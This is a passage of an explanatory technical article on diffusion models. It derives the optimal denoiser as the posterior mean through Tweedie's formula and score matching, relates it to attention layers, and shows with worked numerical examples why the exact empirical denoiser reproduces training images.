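# The optimal denoiser in diffusion models: the posterior mean, attention and memorisation

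## The denoising problem, noise levels and attention layers

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Its central part is a denoiser, a function that takes a noisy input and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean data. In practice the denoiser is a neural network. Diffusion models date from 2015, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that they could produce high-quality images. Diffusion models and their close relatives now also generate video, proteins, molecules and, increasingly, text, according to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026).

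Removing noise is an old problem in statistics, and the best solution under the usual measure of error is the posterior mean, which is the average of the clean data given the noisy input. Theorists can therefore write down the exact function that a diffusion model is trained to approximate and compare the trained network with it, which is unusual for neural networks.

### Adding noise and training a network to remove it

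A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with 50,000 training images, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. Write x for this clean vector. The noisy version is

y = x + σz

where z is a vector of independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and σ, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. If a pixel has the value 0.3, the noise level is 0.5 and the random draw is −1.2, the noisy pixel is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

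A diffusion model has to work across a wide range of noise levels. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses noise with standard deviations from 0.002 to 80, for data with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With pixel values between −1 and 1, neighbouring shades on the usual 256-step scale are about 0.008 apart, so noise at the bottom of the range is invisible. At the top, the noise is about 160 times as large as the variation in the images, and the result is practically indistinguishable from pure noise.

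The training loop is short. Take a clean example x from the training set, pick a noise level σ, draw z, and form y. Give y and σ to the network, which returns its estimate D(y, σ). Compute the squared error

‖D(x + σz, σ) − x‖²

and adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. Then repeat with new examples and new noise, typically for many thousands of steps. Nobody has to label anything, since the clean example is itself the right answer.

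Even the best network cannot reduce the error to zero, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one and the network has to give a single answer for all of them. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those images, weighted by their probability, so at high noise levels the best estimate is a blur close to the average of the whole dataset. At very low levels, the remaining noise is hard to detect and hardly matters. Karras and colleagues found that training could reduce the error significantly only at intermediate levels, so they draw σ from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred near 0.3.

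### Generating an image from noise

A good denoiser does not generate anything by itself. Given pure noise, it returns the blur. The sampler, the procedure that produces images, instead uses the denoiser as a guide and asks it for a new estimate at each of a series of falling noise levels. It starts with y equal to σ_max times a random Gaussian vector, with σ_max = 80 for instance, and follows the equation

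dy/dσ = (y − D(y, σ))/σ

downwards until σ is almost zero. The difference y − D(y, σ) is the denoiser's estimate of the noise in y. Dividing by σ gives the rate at which y should change as the noise level changes.

A small step from level σ to a lower level σ′ then gives

y′ = (σ′/σ) y + (1 − σ′/σ) D(y, σ).

At each step, the sampler moves the image a little way along the straight line towards the current denoised estimate. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) interprets the equation the same way. Suppose a single pixel has y = 3 at σ = 2, and the denoiser returns 1, so the estimated noise is 2. A step to σ′ = 1.5 gives 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. The pixel is now 1.5 from the estimate instead of 2, so the distance has shrunk in the same proportion as σ. The sampler then runs the denoiser again at the new point, and the next step moves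 towards the new estimate, which will usually differ from 1.

A single step to σ = 0 would land exactly on the denoiser's first output, which is blurry. Small steps avoid this because the denoiser's estimate sharpens as σ falls. At high noise the estimate is little more than the average of the data, but at lower noise fewer clean images are plausible, so it becomes more detailed. Karras and colleagues observed that most of this change happens in a narrow band of noise levels, and that the path is nearly straight elsewhere. Their sampler takes long steps at high noise and short ones near the end, so half of its noise levels lie below about 2.5. It also corrects each step by running the denoiser again at the point where the step lands. On CIFAR-10 it needs 35 runs of the network per image.

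This sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Other samplers, including the original by Ho and colleagues, add a little fresh noise after each step. In theory, both kinds produce the same distribution of images when the denoiser is exact and the steps are small. The deterministic version is easier to analyse because the final image depends only on the starting noise and the function D.

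### The other common way of writing the noise

Much of the literature writes the noisy input differently. Ho and colleagues shrink the clean image as they add noise:

y = √ᾱ x + √(1−ᾱ) ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, the same thing as z above, and ᾱ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a thousand steps. The shrinking keeps the overall size of the input roughly constant, which suits a neural network. It changes nothing else. Dividing by √ᾱ turns this input into x + σε with

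σ = √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ).

When ᾱ = 0.2, the input is 0.447x + 0.894ε. Dividing by 0.447 gives x + 2ε, so the noise level is 2. Over the whole schedule of Ho and colleagues, the formula gives levels from 0.01 to about 157. Flow matching, a third family of methods, mixes data and noise as (1−t)x + tε. Its noise level is σ = t/(1−t), which equals 2 at t = 2/3. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that any such mixture can be converted into any other by rescaling the input and relabelling time.

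Conventions also differ in what the network outputs. The network of Ho and colleagues predicts the noise ε, not the clean image. In the x + σz form, a noise prediction ε̂ gives the denoiser D = y − σε̂. In the example with x = 0.5, σ = 2 and ε = −1, y is −1.5. If the network predicts −0.9, the denoiser returns −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3. The error of 0.1 in the noise is multiplied by σ, so the error in the image is 0.2.

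The squared error in the predicted image is therefore σ² times the squared error in the predicted noise. Lai and colleagues show that the losses for the standard prediction targets all differ only by factors like this, which depend on the noise level, so the best possible denoiser at each level is the same for every target. The choice of target can still affect what a real network learns in limited time. At σ = 80, an error of 0.01 in the predicted noise would shift the image by 0.8. For this reason, Karras and colleagues let their network predict the noise at low noise levels, something close to the clean image at high levels, and a blend in between.

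### What an attention layer computes

Many denoising networks contain attention layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made these layers the basis of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer processes a set of vectors, called tokens, together. In an image model, a token might represent one patch of the image.

An attention layer takes a query vector q, a list of key vectors k₁, …, k_n and an equally long list of value vectors v₁, …, v_n. It compares the query with each key by their dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add), turns the results into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values:

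output = w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n, with w_i = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d).

Here d is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax produces the weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Dividing the dot products by √d keeps them from becoming large enough to stall training when d is large.

Take d = 2, the query q = (1, 1) and three keys with their values:

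| Key | Value | q·k | q·k/√2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (10, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.620 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.306 |
| (−1, 0) | (10, 10) | −1 | −0.707 | 0.493 | 0.074 |

The output is 0.620 × (10, 0) + 0.306 × (0, 10) + 0.074 × (10, 10), or about (6.94, 3.80).

The attention weights depend on the size of the query as well as its direction. Multiplying q by ten raises the first weight above 0.999, so the layer nearly copies the first value. Shrinking q to zero makes all three weights one third, which gives the plain average (6.67, 6.67). Changing the scale of the query can therefore move an attention layer anywhere between averaging all the values and picking out one of them.

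A transformer computes queries, keys and values by multiplying its tokens by learned matrices. In a self-attention layer, all three come from the same set of tokens, so every patch of a noisy image can draw on every other patch. In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. The translation system of Vaswani and colleagues used self-attention within each sentence and cross-attention from the translation to the original.

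Ho and colleagues already used self-attention in their denoiser, at the stage where the network represents the image as a 16 by 16 grid, alongside many layers that process only small neighbourhoods. Vaswani and colleagues, working on translation, considered averaging over positions a drawback because it loses resolution, and they ran several attention computations in parallel to compensate. In a denoiser, averaging can be the purpose of the layer, because independent noise cancels in an average. Theorists have variously taken the values, which are the vectors being averaged, to be stored training examples, clean examples supplied along with the input, or other noisy tokens of the same input. Results about one of these cases do not automatically carry over to another.

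### Copies and new images

The training loop draws its clean examples from a finite set, but the aim is to imitate the source of that set. The true distribution describes all the images that source could produce, with their probabilities. We can't observe it directly and have only a sample from it, the training set. The squared-error loss can be defined over either the true distribution or the training set, and its exact minimiser differs between them. The population denoiser is the minimiser for the true distribution, while the empirical denoiser is the minimiser when the training examples are treated as the only clean images that exist. Training moves the model towards the empirical denoiser, because the loss is computed only from training examples.

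Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* that a sampler following the empirical denoiser exactly can only produce training images. Generating copies or near copies of training images is called memorisation. Dodson and colleagues count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This rule would miss a copy of any image that appears twice in the training set, because the two distances would be equal. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, instead compare images using features from a neural network, and count a generated image as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6.

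Marion and Wu separate two properties that are often conflated under the word "generalisation". Novelty means that the samples are not copies of training data, and fidelity means that they have good quality and match the true distribution. Generalisation requires both, since a model could achieve perfect novelty without fidelity by outputting pure noise, or high fidelity without novelty by replaying its training set. The distinction also matters for measurement. When Marion and Wu trained models on CIFAR-10, the usual scores for how well generated images match real ones were almost the same whether the comparison used training images or unseen ones, even while a model was shifting from producing new images to producing copies.

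A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would copy its training images, however many there were. In much of machine learning, by contrast, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. In practice, trained diffusion models usually produce new images. Dodson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and on all 50,000, and generated 256 images under each condition. With the small set, 92.2% of the generated images were copies, and with the full set none were.

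The network trained on all 50,000 images must therefore have learned a useful function other than the one that minimises its loss. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large models do not memorise because training stops long before they would begin to. They see what the network learns in the meantime as the open question. Mirafzali and Marinescu are more cautious about why models do not memorise, and judge that no existing explanation can predict when a given model will memorise.

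## Deriving the best possible denoiser

Measuring how far a trained network is from the minimiser of its loss requires a formula for that minimiser. The derivation works for any distribution of clean data, so it covers both the population denoiser and the empirical denoiser, for which the clean data are a finite list of training examples.

### Why the posterior mean has the lowest squared error

Fix a noise level σ and a noisy input y. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each clean x that could lie behind it:

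p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of the clean data, p(y|x) is a Gaussian density centred on x with standard deviation σ, and p(y) is the density of noisy inputs at this noise level. The posterior distribution is p(x|y), and its average, the posterior mean, is written m(y) or E[x|y].

A denoiser returns some estimate D(y). Adding and subtracting m(y) splits its error in two:

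x − D(y) = (x − m(y)) + (m(y) − D(y)).

Now square both sides and average over the posterior. The square contains the two squared lengths and twice the dot product of the two parts. The part m(y) − D(y) is the same for every x, and x − m(y) averages to zero by the definition of m. The dot product therefore vanishes, which leaves

E[‖x − D(y)‖² | y] = E[‖x − m(y)‖² | y] + ‖m(y) − D(y)‖².

The first term on the right is the posterior variance, summed over the coordinates. D does not appear in it, so no denoiser can reduce it. The second term is zero when D(y) = m(y) and positive otherwise. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, use this split to calculate the lowest error any network could reach on their denoising tasks. Robbins proved the result for a single unknown number in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) by completing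 the square. For a given observation, the expected squared error is a quadratic function of the estimate, with its lowest point at the posterior mean.

Averaged over all inputs, the loss is thus a constant plus the mean squared distance between D and m. A network too small to represent m exactly minimises the loss by getting as close to m as it can. The constant, which is the lowest loss any denoiser can reach, is usually unknown, so the same training loss could come from a perfect denoiser on a hard problem or a poor one on an easy problem.

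When the clean data are Gaussian, everything can be worked out by hand. Let x be a single number with mean 0 and variance 4, let σ = 1, and suppose that y = 5. The posterior density is proportional to

exp(−x²/8 − (5 − x)²/2).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(x − 4)²/(2 × 0.8) plus a constant, so the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 0.8. The best denoiser multiplies the input by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which shrinks it towards the average of the data. Its expected squared error is 0.8, compared with 1 for returning the input unchanged and 4 for always returning zero.

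With data variance s², the shrinkage factor is s²/(s² + σ²) and the error is s²σ²/(s² + σ²). Smart, Bietti and Sengupta extend this to Gaussian data confined to a flat subspace. The best denoiser first projects the input onto the subspace, which removes all the noise perpendicular to it, and then shrinks the result. For data with variance 2 in each direction of an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space, and σ = 1, the noisy input has an expected squared error of 16. Projection reduces the error to 8, and shrinkage reduces it to 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3.

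The proof depends on the loss being squared error, but not on the noise being Gaussian. Suppose that, given y, a pixel is +1 with probability 0.73 and −1 with probability 0.27. The posterior mean is 0.46. Its expected squared error is 0.79, compared with 1.08 for the guess +1. Under absolute error, +1 is the better guess, with an expected error of 0.54 compared with 0.79 for the posterior mean. The best answer under absolute error is the posterior median, which here is +1. A loss that penalises every wrong answer equally would favour the most probable value, which is also +1. Either loss would make the denoiser's output look cleaner, but would break the link that a sampler needs between the output and the density of the noisy data.

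### Tweedie's formula

Computing m(y) from its definition requires the distribution of clean images, which nobody can write down. Tweedie's formula replaces it with the density of the noisy data. Start from that density, for data with n coordinates:

p(y) = ∫ p(x) φ(y − x) dx, with φ(u) = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2σ²).

Only φ depends on y. Its gradient with respect to y is φ(y − x) times (x − y)/σ², so differentiating under the integral and multiplying by σ² gives

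σ² ∇p(y) = ∫ (x − y) p(x) φ(y − x) dx.

Separate the two terms in the bracket. In the second, y comes out of the integral and what remains is p(y):

σ² ∇p(y) = ∫ x p(x) φ(y − x) dx − y p(y).

Now divide by p(y). By Bayes' rule, p(x) φ(y − x)/p(y) is the posterior p(x|y), so the integral becomes the posterior mean. On the left, ∇p(y)/p(y) is the gradient of log p(y), which researchers call the score. Rearranging gives

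E[x|y] = y + σ² ∇log p(y).

The score points towards more probable noisy inputs, so the best denoiser moves y in that direction by σ² times the length of the score. Raphan and Simoncelli (2011), in *Least Squares Estimation Without Priors or Supervision*, give the same derivation for one coordinate and stress that it assumes only squared error and Gaussian noise. The clean data need not have a density, because the added noise makes p(y) smooth even if the data sit on a few isolated points.

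In the Gaussian example, y has variance 4 + 1 = 5, so log p(y) is −y²/10 plus a constant and the score is −y/5. At y = 5 the score is −1, and Tweedie's formula gives 5 + 1 × (−1) = 4, as before.

The formula grew out of the problem of estimating the hidden parameter behind each of many observations without knowing how the parameters are distributed. Robbins showed that the observations alone can be enough. If they are Poisson counts, the best estimate of the rate behind a count of k is (k + 1) p(k + 1)/p(k), where p(k) is the overall frequency of the count k. For example, if 100 observations have a count of 2 and 40 have a count of 3, the estimated rate behind a count of 2 is 3 × 40/100 = 1.2.

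The last example in Robbins's paper, which he credited to M. C. K. Tweedie, covers any observation whose probability has the form exp(λy) f(y) h(λ), where λ is the hidden parameter. The posterior mean of λ is then the derivative of log(p(y)/f(y)). Gaussian noise fits this form with λ = x/σ² and f(y) = exp(−y²/2σ²), as *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* (Zhang, 2003) explains. In this case the derivative is d/dy log p(y) + y/σ², and multiplying it by σ² gives the formula above. Koichi Miyasawa published the Gaussian case in 1961.

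Bradley Efron brought the formula back to statisticians' attention in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). When a study produces thousands of estimates, the largest few are likely to be too large, because chance errors helped make them the largest. Efron used the formula to correct each estimate by an amount that depends on how all the estimates are distributed.

### Predicting the clean data, the noise or the score

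Since y = x + σz, taking the average of both sides for a given y yields y = E[x|y] + σE[z|y]. Combined with Tweedie's formula, this links the three quantities that a diffusion network might predict:

∇log p(y) = (E[x|y] − y)/σ² = −E[z|y]/σ.

Given y and σ, any one of the clean estimate, the noise estimate and the score determines the other two. In the Gaussian example, the clean estimate is 4, the noise estimate is 1 and the score is −1. Converting the clean estimate to the score magnifies errors at low noise. At σ = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the clean estimate becomes an error of 10 in the score.

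Training a network s(y) to match the score seems impossible at first, because the score of real data is unknown and cannot serve as a target. Pascal Vincent found a way round this in 2011. For each noisy training input, the actual noise z is known, and the equation above shows that −z/σ has the score as its average for a given y. The split of the squared error therefore applies again, with −z/σ in place of x:

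E‖s(y) + z/σ‖² = E‖s(y) − ∇log p(y)‖² + constant.

The constant is the variance of −z/σ that remains once y is known, and it does not depend on the network. Minimising the left side therefore also minimises the distance to the unknown score, and the left side can be computed from clean examples and random numbers alone. Mirafzali and Marinescu trace later training methods, including flow matching, to the same idea of replacing an unknown target with a random one that equals it on average.

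Vincent was studying denoising autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a corrupted input. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio then showed in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) that a trained denoising autoencoder estimates the score. Diffusion training applies the same principle at many noise levels with a single network. When the inputs used by Ho and colleagues are written as x + σz, their noise-prediction loss is Vincent's loss multiplied by σ² at each noise level.

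An older method, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005, avoids clean examples altogether. Raphan and Simoncelli derive a closely related result from Tweedie's formula. Write a denoiser for a single number as D(y) = y + g(y), where g is the correction it makes, and expand its squared error:

E[(x − D(y))²] = E[g(y)²] + 2E[g(y)(y − x)] + σ².

In the middle term, replace x by its posterior mean, which makes y − x equal to −σ² p′(y)/p(y) on average. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to g, and the error becomes

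E[g(y)² + 2σ²g′(y)] + σ².

Charles Stein had derived this expression another way in 1981. It contains no clean data, so a large sample of noisy inputs is enough to estimate a denoiser's error or to train one. In the Gaussian example, g(y) = −y/5, so the average of g² is 0.2 and g′ is −0.2. The error is 0.2 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.8, the same as before. Setting g = σ²s turns the expression into Hyvärinen's training loss for the score, up to an added constant and a constant factor. With many coordinates, g′ becomes a sum of one derivative per coordinate, 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image. Computing these derivatives at every training step takes a lot of computation, and Vincent's loss doesn't need them.

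### The denoiser's slope as a measure of uncertainty

The posterior mean is one number per coordinate, but its rate of change also contains the spread of the posterior. Take the logarithm of Bayes' rule and differentiate with respect to y. The Gaussian term contributes (x − y)/σ², and log p(y) contributes the score, which Tweedie's formula writes as (m(y) − y)/σ². Subtracting one from the other gives

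∇ log p(x|y) = (x − m(y))/σ².

When y increases slightly, then, clean values above the posterior mean gain probability and values below it lose probability, in proportion to their distance from the mean. The posterior mean is the integral of x p(x|y), so its derivative is the average of x(x − m(y))/σ², which is the posterior variance divided by σ². With several coordinates, the same step gives

Cov(x|y) = σ² J(y),

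where J is the Jacobian of the denoiser, the table of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate, and Cov(x|y) is the matrix of posterior variances and covariances.

For a single number, substituting Tweedie's formula gives a posterior variance of σ²(1 + σ² l″(y)), where l is the logarithm of p. Hayashi (2025) takes this version from Efron's work and uses it in a statistical model for large datasets. In the Gaussian example, where σ² = 1, the denoiser is 0.8y. Its slope is 0.8, so the posterior variance is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

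The denoiser is therefore steep where several quite different clean values are plausible, and nearly flat where the posterior is narrow. Raphan and Simoncelli illustrate the narrow case with clean data at three isolated points. Near the most isolated point, the correction g has a slope of −1, so the denoiser has a slope of 0 and recovers the clean value almost perfectly in one step.

The identity also requires an optimal denoiser's Jacobian J to be symmetric and positive semidefinite, because every covariance matrix is. Ordinary network architectures don't enforce either property. If a network's Jacobian is not symmetric, the network is not the exact posterior mean for any distribution of clean data, and σ² J is at best an approximation to the posterior covariance.

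### Data with only two possible values

Suppose that x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Bayes' rule compares two Gaussian densities, and the terms in y² and x² are the same in both, so they cancel. The probability that x is +1 is

1/(1 + exp(−2y/σ²)).

The posterior mean is this probability minus the probability of −1, which simplifies to

m(y) = tanh(y/σ²),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta's general formula for data at points of equal length reduces to the same expression.

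For y = 0.5 and σ = 1, the probability of +1 is 0.73 and the posterior mean is 0.46, as in the pixel example above. If σ falls to 0.5 and y stays the same, the probability rises to 0.98 and the posterior mean to 0.96. The posterior variance, 1 − m(y)², falls from 0.79 to 0.07.

The value 0.46 cannot occur in the data, but it is the best estimate because any other would have a larger expected squared error. It is a weighted average of the two possible values. A denoiser's blurry output for a very noisy image is the same kind of average, and even a perfect network would produce it.

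### How small steps lead to a sharp sample

The sampler follows dy/dσ = (y − D(y, σ))/σ from high noise to low. With the exact denoiser for the two-point data, its path from y = 40 at σ = 80 passes through these values:

| σ | y | Denoised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.000 |

A single step from σ = 80 to zero would end at 0.006, almost exactly halfway between the two possible values. With small steps, the noise has shrunk enough by σ = 1 for the slightly positive y to count as evidence for +1, and the estimate rises quickly. The path cannot cross zero, because the estimate always has the same sign as y. Positive starting points therefore all lead to +1 and negative ones to −1. Since the starting noise is positive half the time, the sampler produces the two values in the right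 proportions.

The same holds for any data distribution, and Tweedie's formula explains why. With the exact denoiser, the sampler's equation becomes

dy/dσ = −σ ∇log p(y).

If a large cloud of points has the noisy density p at level σ and every point follows this equation, the flow of points, meaning density times velocity, is −σ∇p. Points accumulate wherever more flow in than out, so the cloud's density changes with σ at the rate σ∇²p, where ∇² adds up the second derivatives over all coordinates. The noisy density changes at the same rate, because adding Gaussian noise spreads a distribution the way heat spreads through a solid. A cloud that starts with the right noisy density therefore keeps the right density at every lower noise level. As σ approaches zero, its distribution becomes that of the clean data, so for the two-point data the points end at +1 or −1.

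This argument requires the posterior mean and fails for estimates that minimise other losses. Suppose +1 now has probability 0.8 and −1 has probability 0.2. A denoiser that minimises absolute error returns the more probable value given y, which is +1 unless y is below −0.69σ². At σ = 80 almost every starting point is above that threshold, so the sampler begins by moving towards +1. Only paths that start more than about 1.65 standard deviations below zero later fall below the threshold and end at −1. The sampler therefore produces −1 about 5% of the time instead of 20%, even though each denoised estimate is exactly +1 or −1.

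Samplers that add fresh noise reach the same distribution in a different way. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe it through stochastic localisation, a technique from probability theory. Let Y be a running record equal to tx plus random noise with variance t. Dividing Y by t gives x plus noise with standard deviation 1/√t, so a growing t corresponds to a falling σ. Over a short stretch dt, the record grows by x dt plus fresh noise. The sampler does not know x, so it uses the posterior mean:

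dY = E[x|Y] dt + fresh noise.

For a stretch of 0.0001, the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Whether x is +1 or −1 changes the increment by only 0.0002, a fiftieth of that, so replacing x with its average hardly affects the distribution of the increment. The approximation would be worse with a large step, because the difference would no longer be small compared with the noise. Halving the stretch doubles the number of steps but cuts the error in each step by more than half, and in the limit the simulated record has exactly the same distribution as a real one. As t grows, Y/t settles on a single value of x.

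Under this sampler, the posterior mean is the average endpoint of the paths. Of the paths that start from y = 0.5 at σ = 1, 73% end at +1 and 27% at −1, so their average endpoint is 0.46. The deterministic sampler always ends at +1 from that point.

The number of steps needed depends on the data and the sampler. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) uses a diffusion model of readings from a particle detector, with a sampler that adds fresh noise. The model's developers found that its samples kept improving as they raised the number of steps from 100 to 8,000. With few steps, the simulated energies differed from the data most at the extremes of their range. The deterministic sampler of Karras and colleagues needed only 35 network runs per image.

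A sharp sample is also a less accurate estimate of the original than the blurry posterior mean. At y = 0.5 and σ = 1, a random draw from the posterior has an expected squared error of 1.57, twice that of the posterior mean. Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found the same difference in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, where they denoised a whole collection of points together. Moving the points in small steps recovered the shape of the clean distribution, but approaching the lowest possible error on each point still required computing a posterior mean from its original noisy value.

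## Computing the best denoiser for a finite training set

Unlike the population denoiser, the empirical denoiser depends only on the training set, so anyone who has the training images can compute it exactly.

### A weighted average of training examples

Let the training examples be x₁, …, x_n, each with d coordinates. Suppose that each has probability 1/n and that no other clean data exist. For a noisy input y, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x_i produced it. The density of y given x_i is a constant times exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²). That constant and the factor 1/n are the same for every example, so they cancel and leave

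w_i(y) = exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖y − x_j‖²/2σ²).

These probabilities are the posterior weights. The posterior mean is the average of the training examples with these weights:

m̂(y) = w₁(y) x₁ + … + w_n(y) x_n.

Karras and colleagues wrote out the formula for diffusion models, deriving it directly from the training loss. Adding Gaussian noise to a training image can produce any y, however improbable, so the loss determines the best output for every y.

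Statisticians know the formula as Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, after Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson, who proposed it independently in 1964. Their method predicts a response at y by averaging the observed responses, with more weight on observations made close to y. In denoising, the training examples are both the locations and the responses, and σ is the width of the Gaussian weighting. Statisticians normally choose the width to suit the amount of data, because too small a width makes the prediction follow single observations. A diffusion sampler, however, reduces σ almost to zero regardless of the number of examples.

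Only differences in squared distance affect the weights. The ratio of two weights is

w_i/w_j = exp((‖y − x_j‖² − ‖y − x_i‖²)/2σ²),

so halving σ raises every such ratio to its fourth power. The weights have the same softmax form as attention weights, and an attention layer can compute them.

### Avoiding underflow

Coding the formula directly fails for images. If y = x_i + σz, then ‖y − x_i‖²/2σ² equals ‖z‖²/2, which is close to d/2 at every noise level. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 1,536, and exp(−1,536) is about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷. The smallest positive double-precision number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the exponential rounds to zero even for the example that produced y, and the program divides zero by zero.

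The standard remedy is to shift the exponents before exponentiating:

1. Compute ℓ_i = −‖y − x_i‖²/2σ² for every training example.
2. Find the largest of these values, ℓ_max.
3. Compute exp(ℓ_i − ℓ_max) for every example.
4. Divide each result by their sum to get the weights.
5. Average the training examples with these weights.

The shift multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. The largest exponential is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum cannot round to zero. Other exponentials may still round to zero, but only when their weights are negligible.

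If the training set does not fit in memory, the program can read it in batches and keep running values of the largest exponent, the sum of the shifted exponentials and the weighted sum of examples. When a batch contains a larger exponent, the program multiplies both sums by exp(old maximum − new maximum). One evaluation over the CIFAR-10 training set compares y with about 154 million stored pixel values. Karras and colleagues ran this computation at a range of noise levels.

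### A training set of three numbers

For the training set {0, 1, 3} and the noisy input y = 1.2, the squared distances are 1.44, 0.04 and 3.24. At σ = 1, the exponents are therefore −0.72, −0.02 and −1.62. Subtracting the largest exponent from each gives −0.70, 0 and −1.60, whose exponentials are 0.497, 1 and 0.202. Dividing these by their sum, 1.698, gives the weights in the third row of the table.

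| σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.322 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.303 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.589 | 0.119 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.00000002 | 1.00 |

At high noise, the output is close to 1.33, the plain average of the three numbers. At σ = 0.3, nearly all the weight is on the point 1.

Suppose the three numbers came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. At σ = 0.3 the population denoiser would multiply the input, 1.2, by 4/4.09 and return 1.17, because with so little noise the input is already close to the clean value. The empirical denoiser returns 1.00, because 1 is the only training value near the input.

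At this noise level, the graph of the empirical denoiser against y looks like a staircase. It stays close to 0, 1 or 3 over most of its range and climbs steeply at the midpoints, 0.5 and 2. At y = 2, the points 1 and 3 have equal weight and the posterior variance is 1, so the slope is 1/0.09, or about 11. The population denoiser for the Gaussian has a slope of 0.98 everywhere.

### Why the samples are copies

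Suppose that, late in sampling, almost all the weight is on one training example x_k. The denoiser then returns approximately x_k, and the sampling equation becomes

dy/dσ = (y − x_k)/σ.

Its solutions are y = x_k + cσ, where c is a constant vector. The distance to x_k is proportional to σ, but the distances to the other examples stay above zero as σ goes to zero. Dividing their squares by σ² therefore makes those examples' weights smaller and smaller. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback, in which the path moves towards the examples with the most weight and so increases their weight further.

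Paths that stay balanced between two examples and never reach either have probability zero. With the exact denoiser for a set of clean data, the sampling points keep the density of the noisy data at every noise level. For a training set of n examples, that density consists of n equal Gaussian bumps of width σ, one centred on each example. As σ approaches zero, the bumps shrink to the examples, so an equal share of the paths ends at each one. An image that appears twice in the training set has two bumps and receives twice the share.

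In the three-number example, paths cannot cross, so the lowest third of the starting points end at 0, the middle third at 1 and the highest third at 3. At σ = 80 the dividing lines are at about −33 and 36. The path that passes through 1.2 at σ = 1 reaches 1.03 at σ = 0.5 and ends at 1. At higher noise, a path does not always end at the example nearest to it. A path at y = 2.2 when σ = 2 is closer to 3 than to 1, but it also ends at 1.

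A perfect fit to the training loss therefore produces copies, but a nearly perfect fit need not. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse a simplified model of a very wide network, with about as many training examples as coordinates. They prove that the network's training loss can fall almost to zero without its samples being copies of the training examples. The learned function is then a linear map plus narrow bumps around the training examples. The bumps fit the training targets but barely affect the paths that the sampler follows. The samples are still poor, because by this stage the network no longer captures the covariance of the data. The network becomes the empirical denoiser and starts to copy only after much longer training.

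### The noise level at which one example takes over

The empirical denoiser averages many examples at high noise, and with enough of them it is close to the population denoiser. At low noise it returns a single example. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) calls this change "collapse" and calculates the noise level at which it happens.

Let the coordinates of the clean data be independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation s. Add noise to one training example, x₁, to get y = x₁ + σz, and compare its term in the sum of exponentials with the terms of all the other examples. The term for x₁ is exp(−‖z‖²/2), or about exp(−d/2). For a random other example x, the average term is a Gaussian integral:

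E[exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²)] = (1 + s²/σ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖y‖²/2(s² + σ²)).

Each coordinate of y has variance s² + σ², so ‖y‖² is close to d(s² + σ²) and the last factor is also about exp(−d/2). It cancels in the comparison. The other examples together therefore have about

n (1 + s²/σ²)^(−d/2)

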